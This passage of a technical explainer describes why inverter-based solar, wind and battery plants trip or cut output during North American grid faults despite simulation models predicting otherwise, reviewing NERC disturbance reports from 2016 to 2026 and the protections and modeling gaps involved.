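# Why inverter plants behave differently in the field than in their simulation models

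## What is an inverter-based plant, and what does its simulation model contain?

An inverter-based resource (IBR) is a power plant that feeds the grid through power electronics instead of a directly coupled rotating generator. Solar farms, battery plants and modern wind farms are all IBRs. Before an IBR connects to the transmission grid, its owner submits a computer model of it, which engineers run to predict how the plant will respond to short circuits and other disturbances. The predictions have a poor record. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid, has analyzed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which IBRs unexpectedly cut their output. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* (2024) puts the total loss at nearly 15,000 megawatts. According to *Study Basics for the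 New Power System Paradigm* (2025), from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association that trains grid engineers, none of the affected plants in the published reports had a model that accurately reflected its performance.

### The parts of a plant

In a solar plant, the panels produce direct current (dc). It enters each inverter at the dc bus, where a capacitor stores a small amount of energy. Fast electronic switches convert this energy to alternating current (ac). A transformer steps up the voltage, and feeders carry the combined output of many inverters to the plant's substation, where a larger transformer raises the voltage again. A tie-line then runs to the point of interconnection, where ownership passes from the plant to the transmission company. NERC's *An Introduction to Inverter-Based Resources on the Bulk Power System* (2023) describes the same layout for wind and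 battery plants, with turbines or battery racks in place of the panels. The plant may contain hundreds of devices, but the definition in NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) requires that they be "operated together as a single resource". The plant controller coordinates them by sending set points to all the inverters.

Protection and control operate at several levels, each using its own measurements. The table draws on NERC's *BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resource Performance* (2018), a voluntary guideline.

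| Part | What it measures | What it controls | What it can disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter | Dc voltage and current; ac voltage, current and frequency at its own terminals; its own temperature | The active and reactive current it injects | Itself |
| Feeder relay | Voltage, current and frequency on the feeder | Nothing | Every inverter on that feeder |
| Substation and main-line relays | Voltage, current, frequency, and signs of a fault inside the plant | Nothing | The whole plant |
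| Plant controller | Voltage and power near the point of interconnection | Inverter set points, capacitor and reactor banks | Usually nothing; relays do that |

(Active power does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth within each cycle and serves to hold up the voltage.)

These controls run at very different speeds. The innermost loop, which regulates the inverter's current, typically works in the kilohertz range. Around it, a slower loop holds the dc bus voltage steady, acting within one to six cycles of the grid voltage. It must act this quickly because the panels keep supplying the capacitor when ac output drops suddenly, and the capacitor's voltage rises. In solar inverters, another loop finds the dc voltage at which the panels produce the most power, which takes between half a second and ten seconds. The plant controller is also slow, operating about ten times a second or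 less often, and communication delays slow the plant's response further, so each inverter relies largely on its own controls during a short fault.

### What a fault looks like from inside the plant

Engineers state voltages in per unit (pu), as a fraction of the nominal value. On a 345-kilovolt line, 0.72 pu is about 248 kilovolts. A fault is a short circuit, often between one conductor and the ground, and it pulls the voltage down over a wide area until circuit breakers isolate it. Engineers call a fault "normally cleared" when the breakers work as designed. Normal clearing on the transmission grid takes about three cycles, or 50 milliseconds at 60 hertz.

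The fault near Odessa, Texas, on May 9, 2021 was an ordinary fault of this kind. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) traced it to a failed surge arrester at a combined-cycle power plant, where a breaker cleared it within three cycles. Before then, the voltage fell to 0.72 pu at the plant's 345-kilovolt connecting station, 0.84 pu at a 138-kilovolt station near Fort Stockton and 0.54 pu at a 69-kilovolt bus near Alpine. The voltage was almost back to normal a couple of cycles after the fault cleared.

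Grid planners expect a plant to ride through such an event, meaning to withstand the disturbance within defined limits and continue to operate as specified. In North America, those limits long came from a NERC standard, PRC-024, whose curves define a "no trip zone" of voltage and duration. The curves apply at the point of interconnection. An inverter at the far end of a feeder may experience a higher or lower voltage than the curves show, but in its 2018 guideline NERC still expects the inverter to stay on. Plants are not required to trip outside the zone, and in the same guideline NERC asks owners to set their protection as wide as the equipment can safely tolerate.

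As long as the voltage stays within about 10 percent of nominal, the plant controller governs the response. Below roughly 0.9 pu, it freezes its commands and the faster controls in the inverters take over. Depending on their programming, some inverters keep injecting current, while others go into momentary cessation, in which the software blocks the switches and the inverter stays connected but injects neither active nor reactive current until the voltage recovers. Manufacturers told NERC that this behavior came from standards for small inverters on local distribution networks, which had to stop injecting current during abnormal voltage to keep those networks safe. It then spread unintentionally to large plants.

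A model of momentary cessation needs the voltage threshold, the delay before current returns and the rate at which it then rises. For older plants that cannot eliminate momentary cessation, NERC recommends a delay of one to three cycles and a full return of current within one second. The plant controller can delay this recovery if it resumes control too early and applies the slow ramp limit meant for normal operation.

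A trip lasts longer. A protective function shuts the inverter down and the switches stop within microseconds, but the restart often takes one or two minutes. Many large plants also had a five-minute restart timer, another carryover from distribution practice.

### The phase-locked loop

Conventional inverters use a phase-locked loop (PLL) to continuously track the phase of the grid's voltage wave so they can inject current in step with it. *High-Level Overview of Inverter-Based Resources (IBRs)* (Hoke, 2023) calls these inverters grid-following because they track an existing wave and base all their other controls on it. Grid-forming inverters, which generate their own voltage wave, are newer on large grids.

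In a typical design the PLL holds an estimate θ of the grid's true phase angle φ. It converts the three measured phase voltages into two numbers, in a frame that rotates with the estimate:

Vd = V cos(φ − θ)  and  Vq = V sin(φ − θ)

Here V is the magnitude of the voltage. Vq is zero and Vd equals V when the estimated angle is correct. Otherwise, a controller adjusts the estimated frequency, based on Vq and its sum over time, until the estimated angle is correct and Vq returns to zero.

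So the loop can correct its angle only by changing its frequency, which causes a problem when a fault makes the voltage phase jump. In a simulated example in the 2018 guideline, the voltage drops to 0.5 pu for about six cycles, and its phase jumps by −60 degrees at the start and 170 degrees at the end, while the true frequency stays constant. The PLL recovers the angle within a couple of cycles, but its frequency output spikes while it does so. A protective function that used the raw output would register a frequency disturbance that never occurred on the grid.

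A synchronous generator, used in steam, gas and hydro plants, needs no such estimate. Its heavy rotor turns in step with the grid, and that rotation directly produces the voltage wave. In a fault it delivers four to seven times its rated current, by Hoke's figures, and the governor that adjusts its mechanical power needs more than half a second to act. For the first 50 milliseconds, magnetism and inertia determine most of the response, which an engineer can calculate from the machine's mass and windings. An inverter delivers little more than its normal current, because its switches would not survive much more, and its code and settings determine how much of that current is active or reactive. ESIG therefore calls synchronous machines "easy" to model and describes inverter controls as complex, unstandardized and often patented. The difference is one of degree, because conventional plants also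 have protection and sensitive auxiliary equipment. At Odessa, a unit of the combined-cycle plant partly tripped.

### Positive-sequence and EMT models

Most grid studies use a positive-sequence model, which also goes by the names RMS, phasor-domain and transient-stability model. It reduces the three phases to a single quantity, the balanced part of the voltage or current at the grid's fundamental frequency:

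V1 = (Va + aVb + a²Vc) / 3

where a stands for a rotation of 120 degrees. With all three phases healthy, V1 is simply the phase voltage. Suppose that a fault takes phase A to zero and leaves the other two untouched. V1 is then 0.67 pu. A relay on phase A would measure zero, but the simulation contains only the 0.67. Plant protection often does act on single phases, and NERC's 2018 guideline warns that positive-sequence tools may for this reason fail to show a trip. It leaves the engineer to judge when to trip the plant by hand.

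An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model computes the actual waveform of each phase. It advances in steps of microseconds, while a positive-sequence program uses steps of milliseconds. A 50-millisecond fault takes 1,000 steps at 50 microseconds each, compared with ten at 5 milliseconds each. The smaller steps allow the model to represent the PLL, the current loops and the fastest protections. Hoke estimates that positive-sequence tools can miss anything faster than a few hertz. However, EMT simulations take orders of magnitude longer to run, so planners still rely on positive-sequence programs to study whole regions.

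EMT models also simplify the plant. For most studies, NERC's *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling for BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resources* (2023) recommends an aggregate model, with one large inverter in place of many and one equivalent cable in place of the feeders. This assumes that all inverters of a type respond in the same way at the same time. In a real plant, some inverters may trip while their neighbors, at slightly different voltages, keep running, which a single aggregate inverter cannot directly reproduce.

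### Standard library and user-defined models

Whichever way the simulation computes voltage, someone has to supply the equations for the plant's controls. A standard library model comes with the simulation software and consists of ready-made blocks. A working group at WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, developed the ones in common use, as WECC's *Converting REEC_B to REEC_A/D for Solar PV Generators* recounts. Three blocks make up a solar plant:

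- The plant control block (REPC) compares voltage, frequency and power at the plant's connection with their set points, and issues references for active and reactive power.
- The electrical control block (REEC) combines these references with the inverter's terminal voltage and output, and turns them into current commands.
- The converter block (REGC) injects the commanded current into the simulated network.

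Models of wind plants need additional blocks for the blades and drive train, and a separate module represents voltage and frequency protection. Every plant modeled this way shares the same equations, so only the choice of blocks and their parameters make the model specific to a site. The software manuals list default values, but NERC warns in its 2024 alert that these are only for getting a simulation started and cannot replace a site's own settings.

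A user-defined model contains equations written for one manufacturer's equipment. It often arrives as compiled code that the user cannot read, and the code is sometimes the same as in the real controller. In its alert, NERC considers standard library models good enough for simulations of an entire interconnection, but recommends equipment-specific models for detailed studies of the area around a plant.

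According to ESIG, user-defined models in the mid-2010s were poorly documented, leaked memory and often misrepresented the actual products, so the industry built a common library of generic models instead. Manufacturers now advise against using that library for site-specific studies, although they have a commercial interest because they supply the user-defined models. ESIG also points out that all but a handful of the plants in NERC's disturbance reports had generic models. This is limited evidence against generic models, because planners in much of North America required them and discouraged or refused user-defined ones, so most plants that behaved well would have had generic models too.

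The choice between a generic and a manufacturer's model is separate from the choice between positive-sequence and EMT simulation, because either kind of simulation can use either kind of model. ESIG insists that a badly built EMT model is just as wrong as a badly built positive-sequence one. For example, positive-sequence simulations do not model the function that trips an inverter when its PLL loses the grid's angle, and older EMT models generally left it out too, according to NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Performance Issues Public Report* (2023).

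### Who builds, submits and checks the model

Manufacturers build the models of their inverters and plant controllers. The plant's owner, or a consultant, adjusts the parameters to the site, adds the transformers and cables, and combines the pieces into a model of the whole plant. The owner then submits it to the transmission planner, the organization that studies that part of the grid and assesses how the plant will affect it. Grid operators also need the models to study day-to-day operation. The planner depends heavily on what the owner submits, but at that stage the owner has often not chosen the equipment, let alone the as-left settings, which are the settings in the equipment when commissioning ends.

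In the United States, NERC drafts mandatory reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC, a government agency, certified NERC for this role in 2006, and either body can enforce the standards. NERC also issues guidelines, which are only advice. Six regional entities work alongside NERC, including WECC in the west and Texas RE in Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a grid operator, runs most of the Texas system and sets its own connection rules. After the Odessa fault, ERCOT submitted a first report, and NERC and Texas RE investigated.

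In February 2026 FERC approved new modeling standards and definitions of two ways to check a model. Under FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), model verification means "confirming that model structure and parameter values are representative of" the design and settings of the equipment or facility, by "reviewing equipment or facility design and settings documentation". Model validation means "comparing simulation results with measurements" to assess how closely the model's behavior matches what was measured.

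A model can pass one check and fail the other. If a technician changed a setting on site and nobody updated the paperwork, the model may match every document and still be wrong about the plant. A model may also closely reproduce a recorded voltage dip that was too mild to trigger any protection, in which case the match is not evidence that the protection is modeled correctly. Older documents use the terms differently. NERC's 2023 guideline on EMT models uses "verification" to mean that a model meets performance and quality requirements, while the 2024 alert reserves the word for a match with the equipment installed in the field, which requires more than a review of documents.

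## What happened in the disturbances from Blue Cut to today?

The disturbances that NERC has reviewed began in 2016 with a wildfire in Southern California. The 2021 Odessa fault was not the largest of them.

### The Blue Cut fire

The Blue Cut fire started in the Cajon Pass at 10:36 a.m. on August 16, 2016, and moved quickly toward a corridor of five high-voltage lines. By the end of the day it had caused thirteen faults on 500-kilovolt lines and two on 287-kilovolt lines. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), all fifteen cleared normally, and only four led to a loss of solar output.

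The worst disturbance came at 11:45 a.m., when a fault joined two phases of a 500-kilovolt line for 2.5 cycles, or about 42 milliseconds. Solar plants across a wide area cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, even though their connections to the grid were intact.

About 700 megawatts tripped because inverters miscalculated the frequency. The fault distorted the voltage wave and made its phase jump, and the PLLs briefly computed a frequency below 57 hertz. The inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at that level. The actual frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 hertz, and it fell that far only because so much generation had stopped. The manufacturers later fed recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one inverter model again computed a frequency close to 57 hertz. The trip setting came from PRC-024, which listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 hertz. Many manufacturers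 misread this as a requirement.

Roughly 450 megawatts went into momentary cessation when the voltage fell below 0.9 pu, and took about two minutes to ramp back up. Another 100 megawatts or so tripped on dc overcurrent protection, for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating when NERC published its report. (These estimates add up to slightly more than the measured total.)

About two-thirds of the lost output returned within five minutes, and the frequency recovered after seven minutes. Three plants kept a combined 400 megawatts off the grid until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to curtail. Three more faults that afternoon reduced output by 234, 311 and 30 megawatts. These losses might have been larger if those three plants had been running at full output.

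Southern California Edison, which owns the 500-kilovolt lines, and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, found that solar output had dropped after seven more faults by May 2017, once by 579 megawatts. A joint task force of NERC and WECC estimated from simulations that a single fault could pull the voltage below 0.9 pu at about 7,200 megawatts of inverters. If all of them stopped injecting current and came back too slowly, the frequency could fall far enough to trigger the relays that cut off customers to protect the rest of the grid. The task force concluded that inverters should restore their output within five seconds.

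### The two Odessa events

A surge arrester near Odessa failed at 11:21 a.m. on May 9, 2021, while a combined-cycle plant was starting up for a test. The failure led to the first widespread loss of solar output in Texas. NERC and Texas RE counted a reduction of 1,340 megawatts: 1,112 from solar plants, 36 from wind plants and 192 from the combined-cycle plant. Affected solar plants were as far as 200 miles from the fault. The Texas grid's frequency dropped to 59.817 hertz. A smaller event on June 26 tripped solar plants again.

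On June 4, 2022, at 12:59 p.m., another arrester failed in the Odessa area, this time on the 345-kilovolt system. The voltage dip was about as deep as in the first event, with a low of 0.714 pu on a 345-kilovolt line, but much more generation was lost. ERCOT's *Odessa Disturbance 2 Update* (2022) estimates the loss at 2,560 megawatts, with 1,709 from 14 solar plants and 851 from thermal plants. NERC's final count was 2,555 megawatts, including 1,711 of solar.

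This time the frequency fell to 59.7 hertz, the level at which relays in Texas automatically disconnect large customers who have agreed to serve as a reserve. The relays disconnected 1,116 megawatts of load. ERCOT also deployed 1,227 megawatts of other fast reserves, and the frequency was back at 60 hertz after 80 seconds.

### Other events, 2017 to 2024

After Blue Cut, manufacturers began adding time delays to the frequency trip so that inverters would not trip on false frequency readings. This worked at first. NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) found no frequency-related trips during the Canyon 2 fire of October 2017. Two faults during that fire still reduced solar output by 682 and 937 megawatts, mostly because inverters tripped on voltage spikes shorter than one cycle or went into momentary cessation.

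Later faults had ordinary causes. NERC and WECC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* (2019) traces the first event to a failed splice in a power line and the second to bird nesting material on an insulator. The type of fault made a large difference in the event described in NERC and WECC's *San Fernando Disturbance* (2020). A broken wire first caused a single-phase fault on two parallel circuits, and solar output fell by 205 megawatts. Three minutes later, operators re-energized one of the circuits while it had a three-phase fault, and solar output fell by 1,000 megawatts.

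Four more events followed in California in the summer of 2021. NERC and WECC's *Multiple Solar PV Disturbances in CAISO* (2022) attributes much of the lost output to older inverters that cannot operate without momentary cessation. In the August event, these inverters accounted for 447 of the 600 megawatts the investigators traced to particular plants.

Disturbance reviews had mostly covered solar plants until NERC and Texas RE's *Panhandle Wind Disturbance* (2022), which describes two faults during a winter storm, when wind was supplying about 61 percent of demand on the ERCOT system and solar was supplying none. NERC and WECC's *2022 California Battery Energy Storage System Disturbances* (2023) covers two events, the first after sunset. Most of the battery inverters came from companies that also make solar inverters, and many tripped for reasons already seen at solar plants.

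The western grid had its first large solar loss outside California in April 2023. The 921 megawatts lost were more than 57 percent of the solar output in the eastern territory of the utility PacifiCorp. NERC and WECC's *2023 Southwest Utah Disturbance* (2023) identified only causes that earlier reports had already described. In 2024 the western grid had four more events within three months, involving solar, wind and battery plants. CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) does not break down those losses by cause.

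The table lists these events, counting only the output that IBRs lost through their own protection and controls.

| Date and name | Initiating fault | IBR loss (MW) | Technology | Main causes | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 9, 2017, Canyon 2 fire | Phase-to-phase, 220 kV line; then 500 kV line | 682; 937 | Solar | Trips on brief overvoltage; momentary cessation | NERC and WECC |
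| Apr 20, 2018, Angeles Forest | Phase-to-phase, 500 kV line | 877 | Solar | Momentary cessation; voltage and current trips | NERC and WECC |
| May 11, 2018, Palmdale Roost | Phase-to-ground, 500 kV line | 711 | Solar | Momentary cessation; voltage and current trips | NERC and WECC |
| Jul 7, 2020, San Fernando | Phase-to-ground, two 230 kV circuits; then three-phase | 205; 1,000 | Solar | Momentary cessation | NERC and WECC |
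| Jun 24, 2021, Victorville | Phase-to-phase, 500 kV line | 765 | Solar | Momentary cessation | NERC and WECC |
| Jul 4, 2021, Tumbleweed fire | Phase-to-phase, two 500 kV lines | 605 | Solar | Slow recovery after the fault | NERC and WECC |
| Jul 28, 2021, Windhub | Phase-to-ground, 500 kV breaker | 511 | Solar | Momentary cessation; slow recovery | NERC and WECC |
| Aug 25, 2021, Lytle Creek fire | Phase-to-phase, 500 kV line | 583 | Solar | Momentary cessation | NERC and WECC |
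| Mar 9, 2022, California | Phase-to-ground, 220 kV, at a gas plant | 408 (batteries: 124) | Batteries and other IBRs | Batteries: trips on unbalanced current | NERC and WECC |
| Mar 22, 2022, Texas Panhandle | Phase-to-phase, 345 kV, twice | 492; 457 | Wind | Plant controllers slowing recovery; overvoltage trips | NERC and Texas RE |
| Apr 6, 2022, California | Phase-to-ground, 220 kV, at a new battery plant | 498 | Solar and batteries | Batteries: trips on unbalanced current | NERC and WECC |
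| Apr 10, 2023, Southwest Utah | Phase-to-ground, 345 kV line | 921 | Solar | PLL loss of synchronism; overvoltage and overcurrent trips | NERC and WECC |
| Mar 25, 2024, Vincent | Phase-to-ground, 500 kV bus | 1,046 | Solar and wind | No breakdown | CAISO, NERC, and WECC |
| May 12, 2024, Red Butte | 345 kV line | 532 | Solar | No breakdown | CAISO, NERC, and WECC |
| May 20, 2024, Windhub | Broken connection at a 500 kV transformer | 698 | Mostly wind and batteries | No breakdown | CAISO, NERC, and WECC |
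| Jun 15, 2024, Post fire | Phase-to-phase, 500 kV line | 934 | Solar, wind and batteries | No breakdown | CAISO, NERC, and WECC |

### Texas in 2025 and 2026

Recent events in Texas have been smaller. According to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), every ride-through event of 2025 stayed below 500 megawatts. Many of the losses came from individual wind turbines that tripped with various fault codes. Wrong frequency measurements also reappeared during faults and led plant controllers to interfere with turbines and inverters.

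On June 30, 2026, seven solar and wind plants reduced their output by a total of 401 megawatts after a fault on the 345-kilovolt system. Three of the solar plants accounted for 266 megawatts. The fault may not have caused all of the reductions. Moore and Valles (2026) explain in *Recent Generator Ride-Through Events* that ERCOT had told several plants to curtail very soon after the fault, and its engineers were still working out which reductions followed from that instruction. Most of the seven plants reduced their output partially or recovered slowly, without tripping offline.

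Four days later, four faults in a row struck a 345-kilovolt line near Odessa. One of them lowered the voltage on one phase to 0.11 pu, much lower than the 2021 dip, yet Moore and Valles give a preliminary IBR loss of only 214 megawatts. Customer load in the area also fell by about 370 megawatts. The frequency swung between 59.969 and 60.20 hertz within about 20 seconds, and battery plants overreacted to the swings. The small loss is encouraging, but one event is weak evidence of improvement because the loss also depends on how much the nearby plants were generating at the time.

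### What the events have in common

In nearly every case, the grid's own protection worked as designed. At San Fernando, a relay on a nearby line also operated when it should not have, but the larger loss came with the second fault, which cleared normally. The affected plants were often far from the fault, up to 100 miles away in the California events of 2021 and about 170 miles away in the Panhandle.

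Almost none of the lost IBR output came from plants that the fault itself disconnected. The exception is the first Panhandle fault, which was on the line connecting a wind plant to the grid and disconnected 273 megawatts. In California, the fault of March 9, 2022 disconnected 694 megawatts of gas generation. The table leaves out both amounts because planners can foresee that any plant will lose its output when its only connection opens.

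After the first Odessa event, NERC and Texas RE argued that interconnection studies should have revealed every performance problem found in the solar disturbances up to then, since an EMT simulation can represent all of them, but planners seldom ran one. A year later, they were less confident about what studies could find. In the Panhandle, some wind turbines had tripped because of faults in the converters that adjust blade angle, and one because a backup power supply failed. NERC and Texas RE concluded that many such problems are generally not modeled, or cannot be identified before a plant connects, so someone has to find and fix them once it is operating. The two positions are compatible if the first applies to control settings and the second to failing components, but the second implies that better models could not have prevented some of the problems.

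Most of the events barely disturbed the wider grid. In the four California events of 2021, the frequency never fell below 59.91 hertz. NERC and WECC said they investigated these events to find problems shared by many plants, not because the events were severe.

### How NERC arrived at its total

By May 2025, NERC's total for unexpected losses since 2016 had passed 15,000 megawatts, according to *NERC Level 3 Alert*, the compliance firm Certrec's summary of the alert NERC issued that month. The total adds up separate events, and some of the same plants appear in more than one.

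Events have not been selected for investigation consistently. For years, the mandatory reporting rule covered only very large losses of generation, and NERC and WECC acknowledged in 2020 that solar events had been identified on an "ad hoc" basis. NERC's voluntary event analysis program now usually requires a loss of more than 500 megawatts from IBRs, but investigators have made exceptions. The Panhandle event did not meet the criteria, but Texas RE requested a report because so many plants had responded badly. The battery event of April 2022 first appeared to exceed 500 megawatts, and the review went ahead even though the final figure was 498. According to ERCOT, a draft standard on reporting IBR events passed its first industry ballot in January 2026.

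Investigators start from large losses, so their reports cannot show how often plants ride through a fault. On the day of the Blue Cut fire, eleven of fifteen faults caused no recorded solar loss. Reported losses may also be too low, because in several events the megawatt figures came from control-room data sampled once every few seconds, which can miss an inverter that stops and recovers between samples.

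### The Iberian blackout

Inverter-based plants also disconnected in the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. In October 2025, an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, described the sequence as a cascade of rising voltage. Generation in southern Spain, much of it solar, disconnected in several steps. Some of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down, so their disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more plants to trip. In the North American events, by contrast, a short circuit pulled the voltage down for a few cycles before the grid recovered. A study that tests a plant only against such brief dips would not show how it behaves when the voltage keeps rising.

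## Which protections tripped the inverters, and why were they missing from the models?

After the Blue Cut fire, NERC collected data from 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists the reported causes of trips as underfrequency, undervoltage, overvoltage, dc overcurrent and, in one case, loss of synchronism. Inverters tripped for several other reasons in later disturbances. Most of these protections trip the inverter when a measurement stays beyond a threshold for longer than a set delay. Simulations missed some trips because the simulation method could not compute the measured quantity, and others because nobody had put the protection into the plant's model.

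### False frequency readings

How far a phase jump distorts an inverter's frequency reading depends on how long the inverter measures. For a measurement window of T seconds on a grid running at 60 hertz, the reading is

f = 60 + Δφ / (360 × T)

where Δφ is the jump in degrees.

Suppose a fault makes the phase step back by 20 degrees, or one-eighteenth of a cycle. If the inverter measures frequency over a single cycle, or 1/60 second, the step looks like a drop of 3.3 hertz, and the inverter computes 56.7 hertz. This false value lasts about 17 milliseconds, until the step leaves the window. The inverters at Blue Cut tripped within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz, so an inverter with those settings would disconnect. Over a window of ten cycles, the same step looks like a drop of 0.33 hertz, so the inverter computes 59.67 hertz and stays connected. The smallest backward step that would cause a trip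 is 18 degrees with the one-cycle window and 180 degrees with the ten-cycle window.

The example gives only the rough size of the error, because a real PLL does not average over a fixed window and the voltage wave at Blue Cut contained four phase shifts and other distortion. According to NERC, the phase jump is larger in phase-to-phase faults, such as the worst one at Blue Cut, because the two faulted phases shift toward each other. The jump shrinks with electrical distance from the fault.

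The delays added after Blue Cut were five seconds for low-frequency trips and two seconds for high-frequency trips, much longer than a false reading lasts. Only one manufacturer's inverters had the problem, but they were common. Owners who answered a NERC alert in 2017 said that more than 6,200 megawatts of solar capacity was susceptible, or 37 percent of the total they reported.

The usual positive-sequence model cannot reproduce this error because it has no PLL and does not represent waveform distortion. It treats the inverter as a current source that is always aligned with the grid's angle.

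### Loss of synchronism and phase jumps

At Odessa in 2021, the largest single cause was a protection that trips the inverter when its PLL loses the grid's angle. It tripped 389 megawatts at two plants, including the affected plant farthest from the fault. NERC and Texas RE traced these trips to one manufacturer, whose inverters would probably trip when the phase of the voltage shifted by 10 degrees. This protection is separate from the voltage settings that owners usually call ride-through settings, so a plant could have generous voltage settings and still trip.

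NERC and WECC say that briefly losing the angle does not damage an inverter, and recommend that it hold the last known angle and keep injecting current, within its limits, until the PLL recovers. The manufacturer at Odessa agreed that its other protections were sufficient. It began shipping inverters with this protection disabled, but disabled it on existing ones only if the owner asked.

Disabling one protection may not keep an inverter from tripping. One plant, which was updating its inverters between the two Odessa events of 2021, tripped on loss of synchronism in May and on ac overcurrent in June. This led NERC and Texas RE to question whether another protection would trip the inverter instead.

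In the 2022 event no inverter tripped on loss of synchronism, but a different protection also reacted to shifts in phase. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance* (2023), a set of webinar slides, describes it as a form of passive anti-islanding. An island forms when part of a network loses its connection to the grid while local generators keep it energized. This can endanger repair crews, so inverters on distribution networks are supposed to detect it and shut down. The protection trips if the angle between the inverter's voltage and its current changes by more than 15 degrees within 500 milliseconds. An ordinary fault on the transmission grid can cause the same change, yet the manufacturer had left the protection enabled at the vast majority of its transmission-connected plants in North America.

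*Investigating Disturbance‐Induced Misoperation of Grid‐Following* (Karimipour, 2025) also shows that voltage drops and phase jumps from upstream faults can make grid-following inverters misoperate. The analysis suggests that system-wide studies are needed to determine how large the drop and the jump are at each inverter. A simpler test that lowers the voltage without changing its angle would never trigger the phase-jump protection.

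Loss-of-synchronism protection depends on the internal workings of the PLL, which most positive-sequence models omit. Phase-jump protection is easier to model because it uses only the voltage and current angles, which a positive-sequence simulation computes at every step.

### Overvoltage and overcurrent within a fraction of a cycle

Many inverters rode through the low voltage during a fault and then tripped on high voltage when the fault ended. Recordings from individual inverters at one Odessa plant show the sequence. During the fault, the inverters injected reactive current in proportion to the depth of the voltage dip, to hold up the voltage. When the breakers cleared the fault, the grid voltage returned to normal, but the inverters kept injecting the extra current for a moment. This pushed the voltage at their terminals above 1.3 pu, and they tripped.

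The manufacturer had hard-coded the 1.3 pu threshold, so plant staff could not change it. This threshold was separate from the overvoltage settings that staff could adjust to comply with PRC-024. In the 2022 event, inverters tripped when the voltage exceeded 1.25 pu for 0.2 milliseconds.

These thresholds apply to the instantaneous voltage, while the PRC-024 curves assume an RMS value, which is calculated over about a cycle and so responds much less to short spikes. During the Canyon 2 fire, NERC and WECC found a spike that stayed above 1.4 times the normal peak for one millisecond. A one-millisecond rise to 1.4 times the normal peak, at the crest of an otherwise normal wave, would increase a reading filtered over the full cycle by only about 5 percent. An inverter that compared unfiltered samples with the same curve would trip at once.

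Some manufacturers said the ac circuit breaker had opened to protect the inverter from overvoltage. NERC and WECC rejected this explanation because the breaker needs two to three cycles to open, and the voltage spike lasts only a fraction of a cycle. Surge arresters protect the inverter from these spikes.

Capacitors inside the plant can make the overvoltage worse. When one manufacturer's inverters stop switching, the capacitors at their output stay connected to the grid. Each inverter has 1,800 microfarads per phase at 630 volts, which supplies about 0.81 megavars of reactive power. Fifty inverters would supply about 40 megavars, which their controls could not reduce. ERCOT did not know about this behavior before the 2021 investigation. Many of the solar plants in the Canyon 2 event also had larger capacitor banks on their internal network, and NERC and WECC suspected that these raised the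 voltage at the inverters well above the voltage at the plant's connection. Both called the effect poorly understood and asked for EMT studies.

Overcurrent trips are just as fast. In 2022, inverters tripped when their ac current exceeded 1.4 or 1.5 pu for 0.2 milliseconds. The inverters' own controls had driven the current that high during the fault. Products from three manufacturers had the problem, but most of the trips involved one large manufacturer. That manufacturer developed a change to the switching logic and confirmed it on a hardware-in-the-loop test bed, which connects real control equipment to a simulated grid.

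A positive-sequence simulation cannot represent either kind of trip accurately. Its time step is typically a quarter cycle, or about 4.2 milliseconds at 60 hertz, which is about 20 times as long as the 0.2-millisecond delay. The model also leaves out the fast loops that regulate the current, so the simulated current follows its command too closely to overshoot in this way.

### Trips on the dc side

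The Canyon 2 fire revealed that inverters were tripping on reverse current, which flows from the grid back into the panels. Each electronic switch in an inverter has a diode beside it, which gives the current a path when the switch turns off. Normally the dc voltage is higher than the ac voltage, so power flows to the grid. A short overvoltage can push the ac voltage above the dc voltage, and current then flows through the diodes into the dc bus and the panels.

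One manufacturer's inverters treated reverse current as a major fault that required a manual reset at the inverter, and they stayed off for an average of 81 minutes. Several manufacturers told NERC and WECC that reverse current does not damage the inverter or the plant's cables. The protection is meant for the panels, mainly in case of a fault within the plant, and panels can withstand at least one to two times their rated current in reverse. NERC and WECC therefore recommended raising the protection's threshold or adding a short delay.

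The 2022 Odessa event included another dc trip, at three plants with different inverter models from the same manufacturer. These inverters compare the voltages at the positive and negative terminals of the dc bus and trip if the difference exceeds a limit. A fault on one phase makes the three ac voltages unequal, so the power flowing through the inverter pulsates and causes a ripple on the dc bus. If the inner control loops respond too slowly, the ripple exceeds the limit. The manufacturer already had a firmware upgrade that sped up these loops, because the same types of inverter had tripped in California in 2021.

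Positive-sequence simulation misses this trip both because it discards the unbalanced part of the voltage, which causes the ripple, and because it does not represent the dc bus, where the ripple would appear. An EMT simulation can compute the whole process if the model includes a realistic dc side.

### Momentary cessation and slow recovery

Momentary cessation is much slower than these trips, and positive-sequence programs can represent it at least roughly. Guttromson and Behnke (2020), in *Momentary Cessation*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, explain why the standard library model did not. A WECC task force led the model's development between 2009 and 2014, when few inverters in North America used momentary cessation, and did not anticipate the need to represent it. By 2017, NERC reported that most installed inverters used it. Either the practice had spread within a few years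 or the developers had underestimated it.

Engineers can approximate the behavior by using two lookup tables in the electrical control block to limit active and reactive current according to voltage. Each table holds up to four pairs of values. In one example, the inverter can inject up to 1.15 pu of active current and 1.45 pu of reactive current when the voltage is between 0.75 and 1.1 pu. Outside that range, both limits drop to zero.

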